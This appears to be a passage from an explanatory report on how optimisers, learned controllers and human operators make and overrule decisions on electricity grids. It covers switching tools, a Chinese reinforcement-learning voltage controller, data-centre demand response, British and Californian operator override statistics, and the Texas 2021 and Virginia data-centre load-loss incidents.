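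Other system operators are at an earlier stage. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* reports that operational planners at two European system operators are testing its optimiser. It runs on graphics processors, can evaluate tens of thousands of grid arrangements, and loads, optimises and checks a congested grid in under 15 minutes. These results measure speed, and the trial has not yet shown how much congestion the planners avoid. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) says that system operators make minimal use of switching to manage congestion, and calls GridOptions a pioneering tool.

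### Learned voltage control in Jiangsu

The clearest case of a learned controller in a control centre is a prototype at Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of the State Grid Corporation of China, described in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020). The prototype exchanges data every five minutes with the company's energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning to regulate voltages and reduce the energy lost in the lines, without overheating any line.

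Those two aims interact. Leaving out reactive power, the loss on a line with resistance R that carries power P at voltage V is

loss = R (P/V)²

so raising the voltage from 1.00 to 1.02 times nominal cuts the loss by about 4%. A reward for low losses therefore pushes voltages towards the top of their permitted band, where an unexpected rise is more likely to break the limit. How close to the top the controller goes depends on how its reward balances the two aims. "Keep voltages healthy and losses low" doesn't settle that balance, so the developers had to.

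The trained controller produces an action in under 20 milliseconds. This speed is of limited use on a five-minute cycle, since a solver that took a minute would also finish in time. It would help more if engineers wanted to compare thousands of possible situations before each decision.

The developers tested the controller in numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These studies estimate how an action would have changed voltages and losses at that moment. The prototype was also "deployed", which here means that it was connected to the control centre's software. Neither the studies nor the connection shows that any action reached equipment, so it's unclear whether the system was advisory or closed-loop. It's also unclear whether the company still uses it.

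The prototype also retrains periodically on new data, which helps keep its policy current, so the policy running today may not be the one engineers tested last month. Retraining can also change a controller's priorities without producing a new figure for a regulator to approve.

Few grid operators seem to have followed Jiangsu's example. Four years later, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, still described the real-world use of such controllers as underexplored. Several of them work at ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states, so they were well placed to judge.

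Controllers trained to do switching often learn to do nothing, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, because the default arrangement is usually satisfactory and better ones are rare. If the default were best 99% of the time, a controller that never acted would be right that often but useless whenever an operator needed it.

### Asking a data centre to use less power

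Some newer software adjusts electricity demand instead of grid equipment. When electricity is short, a data centre can postpone part of its computing, run its cooling differently or switch to batteries. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026), a collection of news articles, describes how the company Emerald AI coordinates this. A utility uses Emerald AI's software to request a reduction in power use. The software translates the request into targets that the data centre can meet, then reports whether the data centre met them.

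The utility and the data centre agree the terms in advance. The utility sets the largest reduction it may request, the minimum notice, how often it can ask and how long each reduction may last. The data centre sets minimum power levels that protect its critical work. Emerald AI's head of product told Utility Dive that the software doesn't directly control either side's operations, and that utilities keep full authority over dispatch.

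In the two-plant city, suppose 30 of the 100 MW go to a data centre that has agreed to cut its use by up to 10 MW. The system operator could then run plant A at 70 MW and plant B at 30 MW, which saves $300 an hour compared with the usual secure dispatch. If a line failed, the surviving one would carry 70 MW, 10 MW above its rating. The data centre would then cut its use by 10 MW and plant A would reduce its output by the same amount, bringing the line down to its 60 MW rating.

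This works only if the reduction comes soon enough. If the line can carry 70 MW for fifteen minutes and the data centre needs ten minutes' notice, the system operator can count on the reduction. If the agreement allows thirty minutes' notice, plant A has to stay at 60 MW. With only a promise to "be flexible in an emergency", the system operator could not tell which dispatch is safe.

The industry is trying to standardise these terms. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, has defined five classes of flexibility, from help in rare emergencies to stabilising the grid's frequency. A data centre's class depends on how much notice it needs and how fast, how far, how long and how often it can cut its use. Researchers at Boston University found in modelling that AI data centres could vary their computing work by 18% to 55% of their average power use and still meet their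 service requirements. The 10 MW in the example is a third of the data centre's use, so it falls within that range. But modelling and a vendor's description don't show how reliably Emerald AI's customers deliver the cuts.

### What most utilities use AI for

Utilities mostly describe using AI for tasks other than choosing or recommending settings. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that AI helps them forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. In New York, utilities use it to predict outages, and Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, also uses it for customer service and inspections. The state's power authority uses it to analyse drone data and find where vegetation needs attention.

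Nobody has a full count of where AI already chooses or recommends settings. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because "the actual extent and scope" remained unclear, according to Utility Dive. The order uses almost the same definition of AI as US law, so a utility that read the definition literally might also list its ordinary optimisers.

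ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) clearly separates current uses from possible ones. The Texas grid operator was using machine learning to forecast how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day and the next week, and the software updates them every hour. One version averages seven methods, and a separate neural network provides another forecast for some extreme weather.

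ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect abnormal market prices. Most of these anomalies had come from wrong input data in the dispatch program, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under the existing rules. An optimiser with an exact goal can still produce bad setpoints if its inputs are wrong. The tool uses machine learning to look for these errors, while the optimiser still determines the dispatch.

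A forecast can change a setpoint even when an ordinary optimiser makes the final calculation. If a forecast puts the city's demand at 110 MW instead of 100, the secure dispatch keeps plant A at 60 MW and raises plant B from 40 to 50, which costs an extra $500 an hour. The objective function and limits stay the same. This may be the most common way that machine learning affects what power plants do.

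Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use a Google weather model because a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can make its demand estimate wrong by about 100 MW. Buying emergency power to cover a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour, or $1,000 per MWh if the shortfall were the full 100 MW. The utility hopes to save millions of dollars a year, but the announcement included no measured savings.

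Forecasting also suits machine learning because engineers can check today's forecast against tomorrow's demand and compare two forecasting methods using the same day's demand. Switching plans are harder to compare because engineers never see how the grid would have behaved under the plan they rejected.

A system whose reasoning leaves no usable record is even harder to check. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Wilden says this lack of an audit trail, along with uneven results, limits wider use. ERCOT attributes its slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's output, and also lists poor data and a shortage of trained staff among the obstacles.

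A utility's size affects who defines its goals precisely. According to Stewart and colleagues, large utilities can build and test their own tools, while small ones usually buy a finished product and have little power to ask for changes. CAISO had the staff to review its vendor's default penalties, but a small rural utility might not.

### How often does a live system interpret free text?

Four of these systems choose or recommend a change to the grid or to demand. All of them start from quantities that people have already defined:

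| System and method | Exact goal, and who set it | What it chooses | Who acts | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (optimisation) | Five quantities to minimise, set by TenneT | Substation switching | Advisory: an operator picks a plan | Loading of congested lines 10–20% lower, calculated by the developers |
| Switching optimiser on trial at two European system operators (optimisation) | Less congestion within operating limits, set by engineers | Substation switching | Planners are testing it | A checked answer in under 15 minutes, timed by the developers |
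| Jiangsu voltage controller (machine learning) | A reward for voltages and losses within line limits, set by the developers | Voltage control actions | Not established | Better voltages and lower losses in the developers' simulations |
| Emerald AI (optimisation, according to the company) | Size, notice and length of a reduction, agreed by the utility and data centre | Targets for reducing demand | The data centre | Vendor's description only |

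None of the four takes a sentence from an operator as input. PJM's dispatch doesn't either, since even a load bias must be a number in megawatts.

Utilities have begun using language models, but for work other than choosing or recommending settings. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity cooperative, launched a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite in 2025 and offers it to other rural cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues describe field inspectors using VoltWrite through augmented-reality glasses. Santee Cooper is distributing several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise and wants agents to carry out "multi-step processes autonomously". It declined to tell reporters which processes, but said people would remain accountable.

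ERCOT's 2025 review lists a potential use for language models in emergencies, when they could interpret the state of the grid and recommend actions such as load shedding. Elsewhere, it warns that the models' probabilistic nature makes them less reliable for critical applications. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported in July that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding broadly similar tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Funded tools are still several steps away from being used on shift.

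Public evidence suggests that very few live systems, if any, turn free text into grid settings. A language model could also affect a setting indirectly, for example if an operator asked it what a manual required and acted on a wrong answer. New York's inventory may reveal such uses if utilities remember to list chatbots as well as control software.

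## When do operators overrule the computer?

TenneT's operators can overrule GridOptions by picking none of its plans. A program that issues new setpoints every few minutes takes more effort to overrule. Operators can reject a result before it reaches the plants, as PJM's operators may do during their two-minute review. They can also change an input, such as the load bias, and let the program recalculate. They can order a particular plant to start or change its output, regardless of the program's result. Or they can stop using the program and run the grid by hand.

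Some of these overrides are hard to find in the records. Rejecting a result or issuing a manual order leaves a log entry, but if an operator changes an input, the resulting dispatch looks like the program's normal output. Great Britain and California both publish figures on overrides, but they count different things.

### Cheaper units left unused in Great Britain

Close to real time, NESO's operators balance the grid by accepting offers to produce more power and bids to produce less. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a "skip" as an instruction sent at a higher price than an available alternative. To measure skips, a method NESO developed with the consultancy LCP Delta divides the day into five-minute blocks and finds the cheapest set of units that could have supplied the volume the operators bought in each block. The skip rate is the share of that set the operators left unused.

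Suppose the operators need another 100 MWh. A battery offers 60 MWh at £80 per MWh, and a gas plant offers 60 MWh at £85 per MWh. The cheapest option is to take 60 MWh from the battery and 40 MWh from the gas plant. If the operators instead take 40 MWh from the battery and 60 MWh from the gas plant, they skip 20 MWh of the battery's cheaper energy, so the skip rate is 20% and the extra cost is £100. If the gas plant had charged £180 per MWh, the skip rate would still be 20%, but the extra cost would be £2,000.

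In July 2026, operators skipped 241 of 615 gigawatt-hours, or 39%, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report*. The rate had fallen from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. NESO then set a target of 30% for the first half of 2026 and narrowly missed it, averaging 31%. The rate rose to 35% in June and 39% in July.

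These figures exclude units that NESO thinks the operators could not have used, such as those behind a full line or those that need more than half an hour's notice. They also exclude actions that operators took to relieve the network. The choice of exclusions greatly affects the results. *ME BESS GB* (2026), by the commercial analyst Modo Energy, reports that NESO took only 5% of in-merit battery offers (those cheap enough to use) in August, while NESO's own count for July was 55%. Part of the gap may be a real change between the two months, but most of it probably comes from different rules about which offers to count.

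Operators skip batteries more than large gas plants. In July, they skipped 44% of the battery volume in the cheapest set and 26% of the volume from combined-cycle gas plants. A year earlier, the figures were 44% and 38%. Operators used far more battery power than before, but the amount they could have used grew just as fast.

The measured cost of skips is small, even at a skip rate of 39%. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) puts it at £26.56 million for January to September 2025, or about £3 million a month. NESO's total balancing costs were £302 million in July 2026, so skips would account for roughly 1% of a month like that. On offers alone, skips added about 6% to the cost of the cheapest set. The units operators chose instead were presumably only slightly more expensive in most cases, like the gas plant at £85.

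LCP Delta checked NESO's arithmetic but not its data. It considers NESO's cost figure an overestimate for energy balancing, because the calculation assumes that operators know exactly how much they will need. However, the figure excludes skips among the actions that relieve overloaded lines, which LCP Delta rates as a highly material omission, so the full cost is still unknown.

### Why do operators pass over a cheaper unit?

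Some skips save money. Suppose the battery can deliver only 20 MWh before it is empty. The alternative is the gas plant at £85 at 5 p.m. and another plant at £200 at 7 p.m. Using the gas plant first and saving the battery for 7 p.m. costs £100 more at 5 p.m. but saves £2,400 at 7 p.m. The method evaluates each five-minute block separately, so it records a 20 MWh skip at 5 p.m. and no benefit at 7 p.m.

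NESO thinks something like this contributed to the rise in June and July. Operators may have committed slower plants early and held batteries back for flexibility. When conditions changed, the batteries went unused. A decision that looks prudent when operators make it can therefore look wasteful a few hours later.

To find out what causes skips, NESO tested 25 possible explanations and compared more than 8,000 statistical models. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* gives the results of this work, most of which finished in April 2026:

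| Possible cause | Effect on skips |
|---|---|
| Units set aside to correct frequency | Strong |
| Units under contract to provide reserve | Strong |
| Operators accepted a dearer unit in another zone | Strong |
| The control room's own dispatch advice software | Moderate |
| Spare capacity held before the peak | Moderate |
| Lost communication links with units | Moderate |
| Individual operators' decisions | Weak |
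| Difficult conditions on the grid | Weak |

As a guide, NESO calls an effect strong if it changes the skip rate by more than 2% and weak if the change is less than 0.5%. The two strongest reasons in the table, frequency and reserve, are goals that a simple ranking by energy price leaves out. In those cases, the operator skips the cheapest unit mainly to keep it for another job. NESO has since changed its method to allow for units that correct frequency, and plans to do the same for reserve.

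The dispatch software's place in the table also shows that a skip isn't always an override. If the software recommends the more expensive unit and the operator agrees, NESO still records a skip. The skip rate therefore doesn't measure how often operators reject the advice they receive.

The weak result for individual decisions suggests that personal habit explains little. NESO found only a weak link with operators' total experience and a moderate one for people with few shifts in the data. It warns that this part of the analysis has clear limitations. Comparing operators with one another would also reveal little about a habit they all shared, such as preferring a familiar gas plant to a dozen small batteries.

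The evidence that the tools were a problem is stronger. Operators who had to send small instructions one at a time had a good reason to prefer a single large plant. In December 2023, NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily volume dispatched from batteries rose by 425%, and the number of instructions to them rose by 1,347%. The battery fleet was also growing, and *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (ESS News, 2026) reports that it reached 7.5 GW by the end of 2025, but the software probably accounts for much of such a large change.

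Operators also lacked data on how long a battery could keep running. Its price doesn't show this, and an operator who isn't sure may choose a gas plant instead. A new rule required batteries to start reporting by 5 November 2026 how much energy they can deliver or absorb. If operators skip batteries far less often this winter, that would suggest missing data caused many of the earlier skips.

### When an override becomes a rule

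Batteries behind a congested line are the clearest British case of operators acting on a goal that the price ranking leaves out. A battery's owner may plan to export power that the line can't carry. NESO can pay the owner to export less, but the battery is still full afterwards, so the owner sells the same energy again for the next half hour. NESO calls this repetitive re-trading and describes it as rational for the owner but unhelpful for the grid.

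Suppose that holding the battery back costs NESO £1,000 per half hour, and reducing a wind farm's output instead costs £2,000. Holding the battery back is cheaper in any single half hour, but if the congestion lasts three hours and the battery tries to export throughout, NESO pays £6,000. If NESO lets the battery export and reduces the wind farm's output, the battery is empty after two half hours and the total is £4,000. Operators who foresee this may pass over the battery. NESO counts that as a skip, but not in the 39%, which excludes actions behind congested lines.

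From 29 October to 26 November 2026, NESO consulted on how to handle these batteries. Its shortlist includes using generators before storage and limiting how many times a battery can be dispatched during a period of congestion. Either option would turn some operators' judgement into a rule for every shift, making decisions more consistent. But a fixed order would be wrong whenever the congestion was short. If the congestion in the example lasted only one hour, holding the battery back would cost £2,000, while using the wind farm would cost £4,000.

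But operators can't add just any goal. When NESO was choosing its target, some companies also asked for a carbon measure. NESO declined because its licence requires economic and efficient operation, and prices should already reflect carbon (Dyke, 2026, *Skip Rate Reduction Target*). An operator who chose a battery at £90 over a gas plant at £85 because the battery was cleaner would create a skip, even if the public would have approved. NESO also declined to set a separate target for each technology, though it publishes the rate for each and investigates outliers.

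### Adding demand in California

CAISO's operators make many of their overrides by changing an input. Like PJM's operators, they can add megawatts to the demand forecast before the program runs. Between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, they added an average of about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market and 430 MW in the five-minute market, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) from CAISO's market monitoring department. In 2023 and 2024, the evening additions in the 15-minute market peaked about 400 MW higher.

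Both markets cover the same hour, so an ordinary forecasting error should need a similar correction in each. CAISO says the additions are also meant to keep more plants running below their maximum output, ready to increase it. This matters in the evening, when solar power fades quickly. If 430 MW is the operators' best correction to the forecast, the other 970 MW or so looks like a request for spare capacity. The earlier run can start extra plants to meet demand that doesn't exist, and the later run, with its smaller addition, can then leave part of their capacity unused.

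Entering extra demand is a clumsy way for an operator to ask for reserve, because the program treats it as real demand. The extra demand raises prices in the 15-minute market for everyone who trades there, and the record doesn't show how much spare capacity the operator wanted.

CAISO's program could already buy such capacity through a separate product, which pays plants to stay ready for unexpected changes in demand, sunshine and wind. In 2025, the 15-minute market price for readiness to increase output was above zero in only 0.4% of intervals for areas that had passed CAISO's test of their resources. A price of zero means that the program found enough ready capacity at no extra cost. Prices alone don't show whether the operators were buying protection they didn't need, or whether capacity was plentiful because they had already made the program start extra plants.

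Operators can be right to add spare capacity every evening, even if they rarely need it. If keeping 10 MW ready for an hour costs $500, it could prevent an hour-long 10 MW shortage that would cost customers about $357,000, at Brattle's value of lost load for Texas of $35,685 per MWh. The spare capacity then pays for itself if it is needed on at least one evening in 714, or about once every two years. An operator could add it every evening for a year without ever needing it and still be right, so a log full of unused additions isn't proof of bad habits.

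CAISO has nevertheless decided that it can rely less on these changes to forecast demand. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) calls them "a ubiquitous practice" and reports that a pilot programme begun in December 2025 reduced them significantly in the hour-ahead market. CAISO's *Market Performance Planning Forum* (2026) reported in April that the pilot had continued. If the reductions last, some of the earlier additions were probably a matter of routine. But CAISO describes the winter as relatively quiet, so hot summer evenings are a harder test.

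### A reserve product in place of a hunch

After the day-ahead market, operators can also raise the demand that CAISO plans for, so that more plants are available the next day. *Department of Market Monitoring report* (Hildebrandt, 2026) found that these additions averaged 835 MW in July 2025 and 125 MW in July 2026. Operators made none in May 2026 and made them on only two days in June.

On 1 May, CAISO had begun buying a new day-ahead reserve that covers much of the same uncertainty. The reserve has a stated quantity and a price, and it cost $10.6 million from May to July across the three areas in the market. It may have kept day-ahead additions low through the early summer by giving the optimiser a goal that operators used to supply by hand. But it can't be the whole explanation, because additions were also minimal from October 2025 to January 2026, before the reserve existed, and CAISO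 had improved its process for deciding them.

### Orders by hand, and results that never went out

CAISO calls a manual order to a plant an exceptional dispatch. These include orders to start up, keep running, or produce a certain amount. In 2025, energy from these orders equaled 0.41% of demand, up from 0.34% in 2024. The orders cost $8.4 million more than market prices would have covered, or about 0.1% of California's $8.46 billion wholesale electricity bill.

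CAISO reports $6.5 million in extra payments for exceptional dispatch in March 2026 and $4.3 million in April. Together these exceed the market monitor's estimate for all of 2025, but the two sources may define the cost differently, so this isn't firm evidence of a sudden rise.

The 0.41% figure also overstates how often operators disagreed with the program. About 28% of the energy came from plants whose offers were below the market price, so the program would probably have chosen them anyway. Another 13% came from plants that were too expensive for the market. The main reason operators logged for using these plants was to test units, many of which were new and hadn't started selling power.

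The remaining 59% was the minimum output of plants that operators had ordered to run. Much of this was for voltage support in the second and third quarters. The day-ahead program doesn't directly include some of the grid's reliability requirements, so it can leave a plant off even though the local voltage depends on it. It would be hard to attribute the operators' orders to habit when they make up for a requirement missing from the model, although an order that recurs every summer is a good reason to improve the model.

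Operators can also block the program's instructions. In 2025, 63% of the start-up, shutdown and similar instructions they blocked in CAISO's own area were orders to shut a plant down. Most exceptional dispatches are instructions to produce more, according to CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment*. Together with the evening additions to demand, these patterns suggest that operators mostly overrule the program to have more capacity available. They may give more weight to avoiding a shortage than the program does, or they may know that people will blame them for a blackout but not for a slightly higher bill.

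Some blocks correct for bad data or modeling rather than reflect a different view of risk. CAISO lists faulty measurements, errors in its information systems and plants that the software models badly, such as pumped-storage dams. If a broken sensor shows that demand has collapsed, the program will issue instructions to turn plants off. An operator who blocks those instructions is pursuing the goal the program was built for, but with better information. Operators can also block an entire five-minute result, including its prices, and they did so about a third more often in 2025 than in 2024.

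### Do operators reject the right advice?

An operator's override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them bad, and two operators each reject 10. One rejects exactly the bad ones. The other chooses at random and, on average, rejects one bad recommendation and accepts the other nine.

Researchers distinguish between misuse, which is relying on a system where it doesn't work well, and disuse, which is rejecting help that would have been good. A system operator that only tries to reduce overrides may replace disuse with misuse. NESO now gives its operators a tool that shows when skips occur and trains them to avoid skips. The skip rate falls whether an operator remembers a battery they would have forgotten or gives up a sensible plan to save it for the evening.

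*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study when operators overrule the computer, designed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The researchers tested ACAT, a neural network that recommends how to keep the grid N-1 secure, meaning able to withstand the loss of any single component. Operators usually rely on set procedures and their own experience to do this.

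The participant's decisions were hard to score because there is usually more than one good way to prepare for a failure. Wenskovitch and colleagues therefore timed each decision, added up how much the participant changed on the grid, and calculated how far the grid remained outside its limits. The amount of change is useful to measure because a plan that switches off half the generators might clear every violation and still be terrible. The researchers also recorded heartbeats with a chest harness, since the interval between beats varies less when people are working hard mentally, and used questionnaires to assess trust and workload.

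The pilot had one participant, and ACAT was at an early stage of development. Developers could learn from the pilot where the tool was awkward to use, but not how often operators follow bad advice. To measure that, researchers would need more participants and some recommendations they knew to be wrong. They would also need to repeat the test after months of use, because people's trust changes as they get to know a system, and an operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may barely look at the next one.

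*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies in seven countries, warns that people who depend on AI may miss safety problems that the AI misses. They may also lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. False alarms can distract operators and lead to more human error. The list is reasonable, but a utility can't use it to judge how large each risk is in its own control room.

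### Who should have the last word?

A 2024 NERC paper on AI gives the operator "the final input". The paper is advisory, as is the guidance from CISA and its partners, which asks infrastructure owners to build oversight and failsafe measures into their AI systems. That guidance doesn't limit AI to recommendations, and its examples include local controllers that run small trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. It describes language models as typically belonging in business systems, further from the equipment.

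The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027. They may not cover every tool in a control room, since a program that only looks for cheaper dispatch might not count as a safety component.

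The main objection to letting operators make the final decision is that they may be too slow. Suppose one line fails in the two-plant city at A = 100. If the surviving line can carry the overload for fifteen minutes, an operator has time to review a plan and start plant B. But if a relay will disconnect that line after ten seconds, there is no time for approval, and only an automatic response, such as cutting 40 MW of demand at once, can save the supply. Automatic generation control, governors and relays already act without approval.

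The number of decisions also limits how closely operators can review them. NESO's control room took more than 200,000 actions to balance the grid in June 2026, an average of one every 13 seconds. An operator who sends hundreds of instructions with one command has formally approved all of them, but can't have examined each one. Requiring a click for every instruction would increase the operator's work but involve little more judgement.

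Defenders of human authority can reply that people can stay in charge without approving each action, by deciding beforehand what an automatic system may do, how far it may go and when it must stop. CAISO's software, for example, can block its own result when the numbers pass a set threshold, such as a 50% drop in demand within one interval. Such limits suit fast events that engineers have studied. They are weaker for events nobody expected, because they rest on the same assumptions as the controller. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite earlier research which found that errors have the worst consequences at the highest level of automation.

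The meaning of "the final input" therefore has to depend on how much time the operator has. For a day-ahead switching plan, an operator can compare the options and reject them all. For a five-minute dispatch, they can check for obvious faults and stop the dispatch, but they can't recalculate it. For a response within a second, people can only choose the settings in advance, as they do with relays.

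The right to switch to manual is of little use if operators can't run the grid manually. NESO gets some practice from planned maintenance. For 206 minutes on 7 July 2026, it took down the main system it uses to schedule and dispatch generation. It had worked with its control rooms to choose a time that avoided busy periods, and it checked with them again that day before starting. An unplanned failure could happen at a much harder time, when operators would have to make those 13-second decisions with far less help.

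## What harm have incomplete goals done without AI?

People who run a grid or a dam by hand, or with fixed rules, can also be given incomplete goals. Official inquiries and courts have examined four such cases: a freeze in Texas, a failed power line in Virginia, a blackout in Spain and Portugal, and a flood below an Australian dam. Investigators can find a missing instruction after almost any accident, so the useful test is whether a more complete goal would have changed the outcome. It very probably would have in Virginia, but would have helped only a little in Texas.

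### Texas: a list without the gas wells

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, ERCOT's operators were trying to stop the Texas grid from collapsing as power plants failed in extreme cold and frequency dropped. At 1:20 a.m. they ordered a cut of 1,000 MW in demand, and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW, but plants kept failing. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), frequency then fell so low that after nine minutes relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The operators took more than four minutes to bring the frequency back up.

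ERCOT's orders specify how much demand to cut, and the local grid companies choose which customers to cut off. Their plans spared hospitals, police stations and other customers listed as critical. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on those lists, although gas plants supply much of the state's electricity. Cutting off a gas site can therefore make a shortage worse. If a 10 MW cut stops the pumps and compressors that supply a 50 MW power plant, the shortage grows by a net 40 MW.

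Gas companies could have applied for critical status, but the state's application form excluded "field services", and FERC and NERC think this wording could have deterred gas producers. ERCOT did not foresee the problem either, because it doesn't carry out the power cuts itself. An inquiry into a cold spell in 2011 had already named power cuts to customers as one of three main reasons for lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads.

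The cuts reached 20,000 MW by that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

The gaps in the lists can have caused only a small part of this harm. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or reduced their output before anyone cut off a customer. Cold weather caused 58% of the fall in gas production. Loss of electricity caused a little over a fifth, but that includes outages from power lines brought down by the storm, which FERC and NERC couldn't separate from the deliberate cuts. That share was 18% in the 24 hours from the morning of 14 February, mostly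 before the cuts began, and just under 22% on 17 February, the worst day for gas production. Because the total loss was larger by then, a similar share still meant more missing gas, so the cuts probably reduced production somewhat.

The power plants were the larger problem. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, freezing caused 44% of the failures and fuel problems caused 31%. In 81% of the freezing failures, the temperature was still above the minimum that the plant's owner had said it could withstand. ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation for two days. A better list of critical customers could not have replaced that generation, but it would have changed who lost power and perhaps for how long.

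Listing more customers as critical also leaves fewer circuits to share the outages. At the worst point, the cuts amounted to 28% of ERCOT's peak demand. Another 25% had to stay connected so that relays could cut it automatically if frequency fell again. The remaining 47% included the hospitals and other protected customers, so only part of it could take a turn without power. Local companies had so few circuits left to rotate that they had to use some of those reserved for the relays. Protecting every gas site would have left even fewer, and some households would have been without power for longer.

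FERC and NERC say the operators "correctly implemented energy emergency measures". Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW from other grids, so without the cuts the operators would have risked losing the whole grid. In the region to the north, two grid companies did fill the gap in their instructions. They contacted gas companies during the emergency and either kept their sites powered or checked that the sites had their own generators. Their region was cutting far less, at most 2,718 MW and for a few hours. ERCOT's operators had no time to call gas companies at 1:50 in the morning, but the local power companies had almost three days to do so.

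Texas has since passed a law requiring regulators to decide which gas facilities are critical. Only facilities that have prepared for severe weather can qualify. This condition is sensible because a well that would freeze anyway would use up an exemption without supplying any gas.

### Virginia: three dips and out

A data centre's owner wants the computers to keep running whatever happens on the grid. When the voltage drops, batteries take over almost instantly, and a generator can follow. Some sites also have a control that counts disturbances. Typically, if it detects three within a minute, it switches the site to backup power until somebody reconnects the site to the grid by hand. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this approach "3 strikes you're out".

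NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line, as they should. Automatic controls then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, because many faults disappear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused further short circuits. Voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of its nominal value six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

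The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, data centres drawing about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid, and they didn't return for hours. In total, the customers' own equipment disconnected around 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centres.

Both sets of controls worked as their designers intended. The line's controls were meant to restore supply quickly, and the data centres' controls were meant to protect their computers from what looked like an unreliable grid. But the counting rule didn't account for many sites following it at once. System operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but NERC found that they had not planned for losing this much demand in response to a fault. In the two-plant city, this would be like checking what happens if each line or plant fails, but not what happens if the 30 MW data centre disconnects.

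The incident did little harm. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports it. The incident matters mainly as a warning, because the same rule applied to more data centres would produce a larger jump.

Of the four cases, this one would most clearly have turned out differently with a more complete goal. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reconnection attempts and the counting rule. If the rule had required seven dips, those sites would probably have stayed on the grid or returned within moments. Spacing the reconnection attempts so that fewer than three dips occurred in any minute would have had much the same effect, although a line with a temporary fault would take longer to return to service.

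The data centres' owners can reasonably defend the switch to backup power. Their computers and cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage, and after three dips nobody on site can know whether the next will last longer. The switch also looked successful from inside the building because, as Power Magazine points out, the effects on the grid don't appear as a problem in a data centre's event log.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when another 230 kV line failed in northern Virginia. According to PJM, 2,970 MW of data centres transferred to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, its largest loss of this kind. Its operators corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, thinks the likely cause was the sites' limited ability to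 stay connected through a voltage disturbance. Changing the count from three to seven might therefore not have prevented this event.

By then NERC had issued a Level 3 alert about data centres and other "computational loads", WDAD Radio (2026) reported. It is only the third alert NERC has issued at that level. The draft in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists seven "essential actions". Grid planners should collect each site's protective settings, including the voltages at which it disconnects and reconnects, and study at least once a year how much demand could disappear at once. Grid owners should test new sites and install fault recorders. Control rooms should be able to contact the sites directly and give them instructions.

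The alert went to grid companies because data centres are not yet subject to NERC's standards. Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August 2026, but face no penalty if they don't carry out the actions. The draft's firmest goal is to "ensure no loss of firm load" when relays clear a fault normally, but a note excludes reductions that customers initiate, which made up the whole loss in July 2024. Other parts of the draft call for companies to study such reductions and to work with customers "where possible" on staying connected.

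On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory rules by the end of the year. PJM does not expect the requirement to stay connected during disturbances until 2027.

### Spain and Portugal: a ratio in place of a voltage

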